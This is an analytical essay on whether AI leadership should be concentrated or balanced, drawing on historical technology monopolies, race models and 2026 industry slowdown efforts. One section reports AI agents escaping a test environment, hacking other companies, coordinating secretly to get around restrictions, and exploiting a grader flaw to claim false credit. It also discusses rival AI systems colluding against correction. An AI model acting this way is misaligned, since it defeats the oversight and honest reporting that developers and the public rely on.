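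Copying a model helps its owner as well as a thief. The United States had 13 atomic bombs in 1947 because each had to be built, and that scarcity was one reason for its restraint. A company that trains a much better model can run thousands of copies at once in data centres it already has, so it would not have to wait years for an arsenal, at least for hacking. Chips are the part of AI that most resembles bombs, because they have to be made one by one. A thief with few chips could run only a few copies.

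The other important difference between the cases is how the side without the weapon could respond. Tribes without muskets could hurt Ngāpuhi in close fighting but had no good way to deter an attack. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, but it could have occupied much of Western Europe. A country that led in AI would be similarly deterred by any rival with nuclear weapons, as Fearon argues, but not by a country without such protection.

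Hongi's attacks also made him stronger, whereas an American attack would have ruined the industries and cities it was meant to bring under control. With AI, bombing a rival's data centres would destroy the chips inside them, but a leader that broke in unnoticed could use the chips itself or steal the research, and so gain strength from the attack, as Hongi did in 1818.

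## How did commercial technology monopolies end?

Governments and companies have also tried to monopolize technologies with peaceful uses. Britain tried for more than a century to stop its machines and skilled workers from going abroad, but eventually lost control as workers and smugglers evaded the laws. AT&T controlled most of the American telephone industry until the Justice Department broke it up in 1984. The United States government restricted exports of strong encryption for about fifty years, until the internet made the rules too costly to keep. Each monopoly lasted for decades, so these cases offer little reassurance to anyone who fears that a lead in AI could become permanent within months.

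### British machines and the people who built them

Parliament passed its first law to protect textile technology in 1695, according to the list of statutes in *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977). An act of 1719 aimed to stop foreigners from recruiting skilled workers. As inventors mechanised more of the textile industry, Parliament added bans in 1774, 1781 and 1782. By 1786 the laws also covered metalworking and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather, and in 1799 Parliament extended the recruiting ban to coal miners.

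Other countries badly wanted the technology Britain was guarding. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, a man from near Manchester who worked for the French government for several decades. He collected details of English manufacturing methods, obtained samples of tools, and persuaded experienced workers to move to France. From the 1780s, Americans set up societies to attract skilled immigrants, according to *Economic Independence*.

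Emigrants could lie about their trade, though Jeremy found few documented cases. In one, Samuel Mearbeck wrote to his mother from Boston in 1817 that customs officers there had asked how he got his cutlery tools out of England without swearing a false oath. He replied with a line from a satirical poem that blames a false oath on whoever demands it. The officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

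Smugglers also took machines out of the country. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog summary of Jeremy's article, says that they loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even buy insurance. But according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, a machine or a drawing was often not enough without an experienced engineer. The workers who left therefore probably did more to spread the technology than the smuggled machines did. Many British industrialists also opposed the bans, partly because they wanted to sell machines abroad.

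Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 but kept restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843. Between those years, a mechanic could legally move to France and build a machine there that he could not legally export from Britain. Jeremy concludes that the policy had become contradictory and impossible to enforce. It may still have slowed foreign competitors, since bribes and smuggling cost money, but nobody has measured by how much.

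### AT&T's patents

The effects of opening up AT&T are much better documented. In 1956 the company owned or controlled 98 per cent of the facilities for long-distance calls in the United States and 85 per cent of those for local calls. Its local telephone companies bought all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell, and patents on its inventions let AT&T decide who else could use them.

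The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing firms. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, took AT&T's side. It helped get the case frozen during the Korean War, and the defence secretary later wrote that separating the companies would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". A government that depends on a monopolist for its defence may be reluctant to break it up, and the same could happen with AI.

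The settlement of January 1956, known as a consent decree, left AT&T intact but barred it from every business except telecommunications. The company also had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge. These made up 1.3 per cent of all American patents in force.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, estimated how much this helped other inventors. They counted how often later patents cited AT&T's, because an inventor has to cite earlier patents even when they are free to use. They matched 4,533 AT&T patents published before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents held by others, from the same year and technical field, that other inventors had cited equally often before 1949.

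The two groups of patents received about the same number of citations each year until 1954. AT&T's patents received more from 1955, when companies could already expect a settlement, until about 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Each AT&T patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17 per cent more than the roughly 0.115 it would have received without the decree. Citations from individual inventors and young, small companies rose by 32 per cent, while those from everyone else rose by a statistically insignificant 6 per cent.

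Four large companies, including General Electric, already had patent-sharing agreements with AT&T, so they gained nothing from the decree. They did not cite AT&T's patents more often afterwards, which makes it less likely that AT&T's fields just happened to be booming.

Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. A competitor could now copy AT&T's telephones for free but could hardly sell them, because AT&T's local companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made. An AI start-up with an excellent model could also struggle to reach customers if the leading companies controlled the cloud services and software through which customers buy AI.

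### The transistor and the breakup

AT&T had already begun to share its most important invention. From 1952 any company could license the transistor for an advance payment of $25,000, about $220,000 in 2017 money, and AT&T ran a nine-day course to explain the technology. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, describe how Sony, then a struggling young company, took a licence in 1953 and had an internationally successful pocket radio by 1957. They found that later royalty cuts made little difference, which suggests that having a standard licence available to anyone mattered more than the price.

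AT&T's managers probably shared the transistor partly to look less like monopolists during the lawsuit. If so, the threat of a breakup had a large effect before any court issued an order.

The telephone monopoly itself survived until 1984. The government sued again in 1974, and the Defense Department objected once more, but this time the Justice Department persisted, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984. These companies could then buy equipment from anyone, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that patenting in telecommunications rose by 19 per cent compared with similar technologies (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 31).

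| Event | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 1911: breakup of Standard Oil | 15% more patents in oil technologies |
| 1952: AT&T licenses the transistor | 52% more citations of the transistor patents |
| 1956: AT&T's existing patents become free | 17% more citations of those patents |
| 1984: breakup of AT&T | 19% more patents in telecommunications |

The transistor figure is the least reliable, because no other patent is a good match for such an exceptional invention. Patents are also only a rough measure of innovation. Even so, opening up a monopolist's technology fairly consistently led other people to invent more. In telecommunications, this required breaking up the company as well as freeing its patents.

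### Who paid for Bell Labs?

The opposing view is that without the monopoly, there would have been much less to share. Bell Labs employed about 1 per cent of all American scientists and engineers in 1950. When AT&T founded it in 1925, nobody knew which branch of science would improve the telephone. AT&T was large enough to pay for basic research in many fields and expect to use the results somewhere, whereas a small competitor would have struggled to fund the work or profit from it.

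The economist Kling quotes on his blog an argument that almost any mass cancellation of patents would produce a burst of new inventions. Patents temporarily restrict the use of an invention to give companies a reason to invest in the next one. Studies of follow-on inventions could therefore show a benefit even if cancelling patents discouraged research in the long run.

The decree did not lead AT&T to cut research. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. But AT&T still had its telephone monopoly, and regulators let it earn a set return on its investment, so it had little reason to cut back. Watzinger and colleagues say it would be surprising if most companies reacted this way.

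The breakup was a harder test because it took away much of AT&T's protected income. Patenting by AT&T and its successor companies fell by about 24 per cent, or 107 patents a year, but their number of important inventions did not fall. Other companies more than made up for the lost patents. However, the study counted patents only up to 1990, and basic research can take longer than that to pay off, as it did when Bell Labs invented the transistor 22 years after its founding.

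Monopoly also left many inventions idle. An American regulator reported in 1934 that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions they covered. The company was very good at producing ideas, but outsiders found uses for many that it had neglected or, after 1956, was not allowed to pursue.

### A government that restricted software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s the American military had almost all the country's expertise in it. IBM then developed a cipher that became a federal standard in 1977, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains how the government tried to keep control of encryption. Diffie was one of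 those academics, and both he and Landau opposed the government's restrictions.

The government could not stop researchers from publishing, so it relied on export law. It classified encryption as a munition, which meant a company needed a licence for each foreign sale and had to name the final customer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the law did not require officials to consider whether the buyer could get the same encryption from another country.

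The rules also weakened security inside the United States. A typical American computer company earned more than half its revenue abroad, and making two versions of every product was expensive. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everyone.

From 1992, companies could get quick approval for some products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer at the time could crack such a key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years for a 56-bit key. By the late 1990s customers wanted 128 bits.

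In 1991, the programmer Philip Zimmermann released an email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A grand jury investigated for more than a year before prosecutors dropped the case. MIT Press also published the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it.

In 1993 the White House proposed a compromise called the Clipper Chip, which would provide strong encryption for telephones but give government agencies copies of the keys. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* reports that only two of 320 public comments were favourable. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T showed that users could block the government's access, and few people adopted the chip.

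The government gave way in stages and removed most limits on key length in January 2000. Companies needed strong encryption to do business on the internet. Foreign programmers could add it to American open-source software themselves, and a bill to relax the rules was advancing in Congress. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, also wanted Silicon Valley's support. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, one senator called for new controls but dropped the idea within weeks.

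Diffie and Landau judge that export controls on encryption worked for forty of their fifty years, while few businesses needed encryption and a handful of large companies supplied most of the world's computers. AI companies already have customers all over the world, so a government that restricts their sales will face commercial pressure much sooner. But frontier models may be easier to control in one respect, because no one can train them at home, as a single programmer could write a strong encryption program.

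### Does it matter who invents first?

A monopoly on inventing a technology is more dangerous if the inventor keeps lasting power even after others catch up. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the advantage of inventing a technology is overrated. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021) compares two explanations of why some countries overtook others in three industrial revolutions. The usual explanation is that a country dominates a new industry and collects the monopoly profits. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools and computers, matter more, and that the advantage goes to whichever country spreads them most widely through its economy.

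He gives examples in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022). In the late 1700s Britain developed a cheap way to make wrought iron, but iron goods were never a large share of its exports. The main benefit came after about 1815, as other British industries adopted iron machinery. Between 1870 and 1914, European countries were ahead of the United States in science and had sophisticated machine tools of their own. The United States overtook them because it used machine tools in more industries and trained many more ordinary engineers. Japan later dominated the production of important electronics, but the United States adopted computers across its economy more quickly.

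If Ding is right, Parliament worried too much about foreigners getting British machines and too little about training engineers. His theory also makes an AI monopoly less frightening, because a country that buys good models and uses them widely could do better than the country that invents them, but only while the inventor is willing to sell.

Ding's theory is about economic growth over decades. In that interview, before ChatGPT existed, he suggested that AI might take more than forty years to affect national productivity. Earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them and redesign their work. AI that can do some of that redesign itself might spread much faster. His evidence also doesn't show whether a country with a large lead could disable its rivals before the technology had spread.

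The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, is more concerned about monopoly's effect on invention. He argues that central control works well for improving a known technology but badly when nobody knows which approach will succeed, because progress then depends on many independent people trying different things. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite but fell behind in computing, where its planned research city of Zelenograd could not match Silicon Valley. By 1980, Japan's car workers were 17 per cent more productive than America's, but Japan stalled when the most important innovations moved to software. Frey credits American antitrust policy, including the breakup of AT&T, with keeping markets open to newcomers.

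AT&T's history only partly supports his view. The company invented the transistor while it was a monopoly, but outsiders did much of the work of turning it into an industry.

His evidence about AI has also dated quickly. He argued that making language models bigger was not enough, because they had grown 10,000-fold from 2019 to 2024 and still scored only about 5 per cent on a reasoning test. Large models have since done much better at original work, such as the quantum computing proof of November 2026. Heavy spending on scale has clearly worked, but several rival companies did it, so their success does not show that a single company would have made the same progress.

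### Monopolies that have not ended

Studying only monopolies that ended leaves out those that still exist and those whose owners kept control until the technology no longer mattered. A fairer test would list every important technology monopoly from, say, 1950 and count how many survived another ten, thirty or fifty years. Estimates of the benefits of breakups have a similar problem, because governments do not choose their targets at random. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that in the past century AT&T was the only monopolist broken up under the main American law against monopolies.

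AT&T also could not defy the courts, and the British and American governments faced pressure from merchants, legislators and voters. A company or government with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such pressure, so we can infer very little about it from these cases.

### Why an AI monopoly might last longer

**Capital costs.** A young company could enter the transistor business with a $25,000 licence, whereas the largest American technology firms now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A court could order an AI company to publish its training methods, but only organisations with enormous data centres could use them to build a frontier model. Publishing the model's parameters would help more people, because running a model costs far less than training one. High costs are also an argument for concentration, because ten companies with a tenth of the chips each might all progress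 more slowly than one company with all of them. It is unclear how far that argument goes, but three companies were close together at the frontier in late 2026, so building frontier models does not yet require a monopoly.

**Self-improvement.** The transistor also improved through a feedback loop. Better transistors led to new products, which gave companies a reason to improve transistors further. But AT&T needed outsiders for much of this, and some of its engineers favoured licensing because they hoped to learn from others' work. A company whose AI could do the research would have less to learn from outsiders and less reason to share. If its lead also compounded, rivals might lose any chance of catching up long before a lawsuit as slow as AT&T's ended.

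**Secrecy.** AT&T's patents were public, so the government could list all 7,820 of them and order the company to license them. An AI company doesn't have to patent its methods, and a court cannot order it to share an unreleased model that the court doesn't know exists. For now, researchers who change jobs take much of what they know with them, as British mechanics did, but less knowledge would spread this way if AI took over the research.

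## Would equal rivals race and fail to coordinate?

Equal rivals would probably race unless something stopped them. A developer that spends an extra month on safety may lose first place to one that doesn't, and the smaller its lead, the fewer months it can spare. Researchers call this pressure "race dynamics." Each additional rival is also another party that can refuse or break an agreement to slow down. But close rivals may hold back if the danger is great enough and they can see what the others are doing. And a developer with a long lead may not use the extra time for safety.

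### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

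A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If µ is large, ability mostly decides the race, so recklessness helps a team little. If µ is small, a careless team can easily beat a more able one.

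Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best is ahead of the second by 0.2. The leader can then set its safety level as high as its lead divided by enmity and still win. If enmity is 0.5, that level is 0.4. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both come to 0.2 on average, so the second team has no reason to cut corners. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by overtaking it. With a lead of only 0.05, the leader's safety level could be no higher than 0.1, causing a disaster nine times in ten, and perfectly matched teams would take no precautions at all.

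The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give when µ is 1.

| What each team knows | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

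Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose by making its AI less safe, since it will probably never finish that AI. Five teams are safer, however, when ability matters much more than recklessness and each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 10 and enmity is 1, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. In that case only weak teams cut back on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

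More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about where they stand, because a team that knows a rival is just behind it has more reason to cut corners. This seems to count against the inspections that would make deterrence safer, but the teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot make agreements, so they can use information only to decide how reckless to be. Real companies release AI models every few weeks and can respond to what their rivals do.

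### The side that is behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that can use a new technology before they have learned to make it safe. In the model, a long lead makes the leader safer but may make the follower more reckless. A capable follower may use the risky technology while still behind if the rivals are very hostile. If they are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, it leaves the technology alone unless it catches up.

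*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar tendency in people. Players who were behind in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often, and players responded to their opponents' unsafe choices with more unsafe choices. A game cannot reproduce the stakes of a real AI race or the lawyers and boards of a real company, but the finding suggests that a clear leader would still have to worry about unsafe development by its rivals.

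The leader could get a rival to hold back by sharing some of its technical discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact of this kind, in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. The lower limit makes sense because a leader that is barely ahead could lose its lead by sharing. Near-equals competing for high rewards would therefore need another kind of bargain.

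### When rivals hold back without an agreement

An AI catastrophe would also ruin the company that won the race, so even selfish firms have some reason to be careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If the better firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

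Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year, and that slowing down to keep pace with safety research would halve that growth. Both firms are then better off slowing down once racing carries a risk of disaster above 10 per cent a year, but they may still race. They race when the risk is low and slow down when it is high. In between, either can happen, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. A believable promise might then be enough to stop a race.

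In this model, unlike the older one, restraint is easier when rivals can see each other's progress. A firm that can hide a new system until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain by breaking the truce. Unreleased models make it hard to tell who is ahead in 2026, and by this reasoning they also make restraint harder.

However, these firms care only about their own profits, so the risk needed to persuade two companies to slow down could be far higher than anyone else would accept. A 10 per cent annual chance of catastrophe is surely far more than others would accept.

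*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the losses a race could cause. In its scenario, three labs divide their compute among customers, safety and research on better models. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Racing | One speed for all three labs |
|---|---|---|
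| Time to finish | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | about 4% |

Each lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger it creates. If one lab alone adopts the slower speed, its rivals slow only partway. Forcing every lab to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, without limiting speed, would still leave a 54 per cent chance of catastrophe.

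The figures in the racing column are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition between the labs so that they would race at that speed. When he assumes a 25 per cent risk instead, competition for first place still explains a good deal of the extra danger, though less of it.

He also finds that the race would stop if every lab published all its discoveries at once, because nobody could then get ahead by rushing. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Still, the finding means that labs race because they are close enough to overtake one another and expect a large reward for doing so, not simply because they are equal.

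### The case for a clear leader

People who want one side far ahead often start by arguing that a large lead would give it more time. A developer with a two-year lead could stop for a year to study a worrying model and still be first, but a three-month lead would be too short for that.

The leader could also use its position to end the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, wants the United States to get so far ahead that China knows it cannot win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on who may build it. He hopes the two countries can reach this deal before China tries a last-ditch attack on Western projects. Bostrom's singleton would be a more complete solution, since a single world authority would have no rivals.

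Others care most about which country leads. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed that an "entente" of democracies use better AI to gain a lasting advantage, perhaps producing an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In a 2026 paper on AI leadership, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders will shape the rules, and that democracies have a large advantage in compute but could squander it. Anthropic would profit from an American lead, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. If somebody is going to dominate, a government that voters can remove is less frightening than one they can't. But AI could also help a few people take over the leading democracy.

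A RAND paper, which Clark summarises in *Import AI 473*, compares seven American strategies, including dominance, building superintelligence jointly with China and a verified worldwide halt. Dominance may be sensible if the United States can gain and keep a decisive lead, but RAND treats both as open questions. It therefore advises preserving "freedom of action" by funding safety research, ways to verify agreements and emergency plans now, so that the country can choose a strategy later. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks present American policy is closer to pure acceleration.

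### Would a leader use the time?

The United States already has a lead over China that it could use for safety. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports on a November 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He also wrote that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. No single company can use the national lead for safety, because a domestic rival would overtake it long before a Chinese one did.

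Anthropic tried to slow down anyway. It delayed the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also moved more than 100 people from improving its models to safety work and now waits 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Google meanwhile kept releasing new models through the autumn. So some companies give up part of a lead for safety, but how much they can give up depends on their nearest rival.

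The government could use the national lead to gain time by slowing all the American companies together, but so far it has chosen not to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms it gave the industry in September: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". A single national project would have no domestic rivals, but it might provoke China into racing harder, as Forethought warned. Its leaders could also misjudge how long their lead would last, as the Americans did with the Soviet bomb.

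### Does trying to lead start the race?

A country that announces it must win gives its rivals a reason to hurry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that many American policymakers believe the first country to reach human-level AI will win outright, and that this belief has helped lock the United States and China into a struggle for dominance. If leads are temporary, both countries may be taking great risks for a lasting victory that neither can achieve.

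*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how racing countries keep more secrets, which makes public debate harder, and find it much harder to work together on safety research. It also predicts that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. Officials have never faced such a choice, but the prediction follows the same logic as high enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A government that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster will run almost any risk to prevent it.

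But evenly matched countries would keep racing even if they gave up trying to lead, because each may suspect the other of trying to get ahead.

### Can competition make AI safer?

Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be seen as the most responsible. For example, he says that when Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by a particular safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this.

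There was a clearer example on 12 September of a company matching a competitor's safety promise, which a monopolist could not do. Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to give outside evaluators the same kind of access to Anthropic as employees have, so that they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do this too, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

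OpenAI also slowed down after one of its models connected to the internet during training on 20 September, when it should have been unable to. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, and later admitted that this had hurt its competitive position, as Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) reports. Rivals didn't force the company to be careless in this case, but it has since argued for common standards so that caution won't put a company at a disadvantage.

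Companies can most easily copy safety measures that take little time or money, or that employees and customers can see. Letting evaluators into the building doesn't delay a product as much as waiting three months before using a new model for research. Competition can also lower standards, as when the Pentagon turned to other suppliers after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use.

Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. He thinks the example isn't worth the added racing if even the best company's precautions are far too weak. Much therefore depends on how hard AI is to control. A race to the top can spread existing good practices, but it does less to create time to develop new ones.

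### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

By the summer of 2026, AI companies were asking for a way to slow down together. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

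*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the letter's signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary, but did not demand an immediate pause. They said no lab could step back alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This is strong evidence for the objection to balance because it comes from people inside the race, although a company that wanted an excuse to keep going would say the same thing.

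Amodei's September essay set out three steps: outside evaluators at each company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported a slower pace.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to internal controls, a second team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the agreement is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. It contains no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan expects it to reduce some risks without slowing the race.

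On 30 November the companies tried again. Amodei proposed that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as safety improves. Infobae points out that they named no number, deadline or referee. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, notes that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

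Each extra party makes such an agreement harder to keep. If every party has a 90 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others, an agreement among three has a 73 per cent chance of holding, and an agreement among six has only a 53 per cent chance. The real odds may be better, because companies are more likely to comply when they can see others complying. But no Chinese company signed the accord, and any American company that wants to go faster can point to that.

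### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

Laws that protect competition can also hinder a slowdown. Amodei wrote that companies would need an exemption from antitrust law to coordinate their pace, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public remarks, including these two statements. According to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the suit alleges harm to paid subscribers.

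The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that slow down together save money on training without losing the customers each would lose by slowing down alone. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, argues that Amodei's proposed rules would suit large labs that can afford the fixed costs and hurt smaller ones that can't. If he is right, a slowdown would leave fewer rivals and bring an AI monopoly closer.

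A law that binds every developer would be less suspect than a private deal, because the companies would not set the terms among themselves. In Gan's model, it would also achieve more than one lab's promise. Amodei now favours such a law, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella has backed efforts to slow frontier AI development while insisting that a handful of companies must not control AI. The two aims are compatible, though a rule that applies only to the largest models would have to be updated as smaller ones improve.

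### Could rival AI systems cooperate against people?

So far this section has assumed that the rivals control their AI. A different danger arises if the AI systems on every side are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. An American system and a Chinese one might each prefer a deal with the other to being corrected or shut down. Each government would be relying on its own AI to watch its rival's, but under such a deal neither AI would report what it saw.

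AI agents have already cooperated in ways nobody asked them to. Clark writes that in the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents secretly developed a way to communicate and acted as a group. Amodei calls them a "fanatically devoted collective" in which some agents sacrificed themselves for the others' success. Earlier, in June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on an obscure German wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

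These agents all appear to have come from one company. An agent can work with near-copies of itself much more easily than with a competitor's system that may have different goals, so the incidents are weak evidence that rival models would conspire. Models from different companies may still end up with similar goals, for the same reasons that they can share flaws.

A Google DeepMind experiment shows that even copies of one model can disagree. In it, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems under a rule against cheating. After they had solved 37 honestly, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get credit for the other 34. Nine agents exploited the flaw, and five more hesitated but joined in because honest work kept losing to cheating, as in a small race to the bottom. But 24 agents refused and tried to raise the alarm, while the other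 62 never noticed.

The objectors outnumbered the cheats but failed because nobody was reading their reports and they could not remove a false proof. Rival AI systems could protect people by exposing one another, but only if someone reads their reports and can act in time. Developers could make a conspiracy harder by rewarding any system that reports it, since each AI would then risk being reported by the others.

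A monopoly would not remove this danger. If one developer supplied all the important systems, many would be copies of a single model. These copies could cooperate more easily, and there would be no outsider to expose them.

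## Can defenders keep up when many hold powerful AI?

Defenders may eventually keep up in software, but in 2026 they are fixing flaws far more slowly than AI finds them. They would probably struggle more in biology, because vaccines and better ventilation take much longer to provide than a software update. They cannot rely on deterrence in either field once thousands of people have dangerous capabilities.

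### Why threats stop working

A government that considers attacking a nuclear-armed state knows who would retaliate and what it would lose. Four or five states with equally strong AI might deter one another in a similar way. But investigators may never identify a lone user who attacks through hacked computers in other countries. Someone who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear punishment, and a few people would not care even if they were caught.

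Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. With four holders, the yearly risk is 0.04 per cent. With 1,000 it is about 10 per cent, and with 10,000 it is 63 per cent. If the threat of punishment stops nine attackers in ten, the yearly risk with 10,000 holders is still about 10 per cent.

The one in 10,000 figure is only an illustration. Forethought's lowest guess is that one person in 100 million would be willing to destroy everything, and even at that rate, a random group of ten million people would have about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Most such people would lack the skill or materials to succeed, so the danger depends on how much of the missing skill and materials AI can supply.

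### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than caution.

Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The US government could ban nuclear physics, but students would wonder why and some would work out the method, as would scientists abroad. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but only after several cities had been destroyed, and they would need informants and constant searches to enforce the ban.

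His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
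- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

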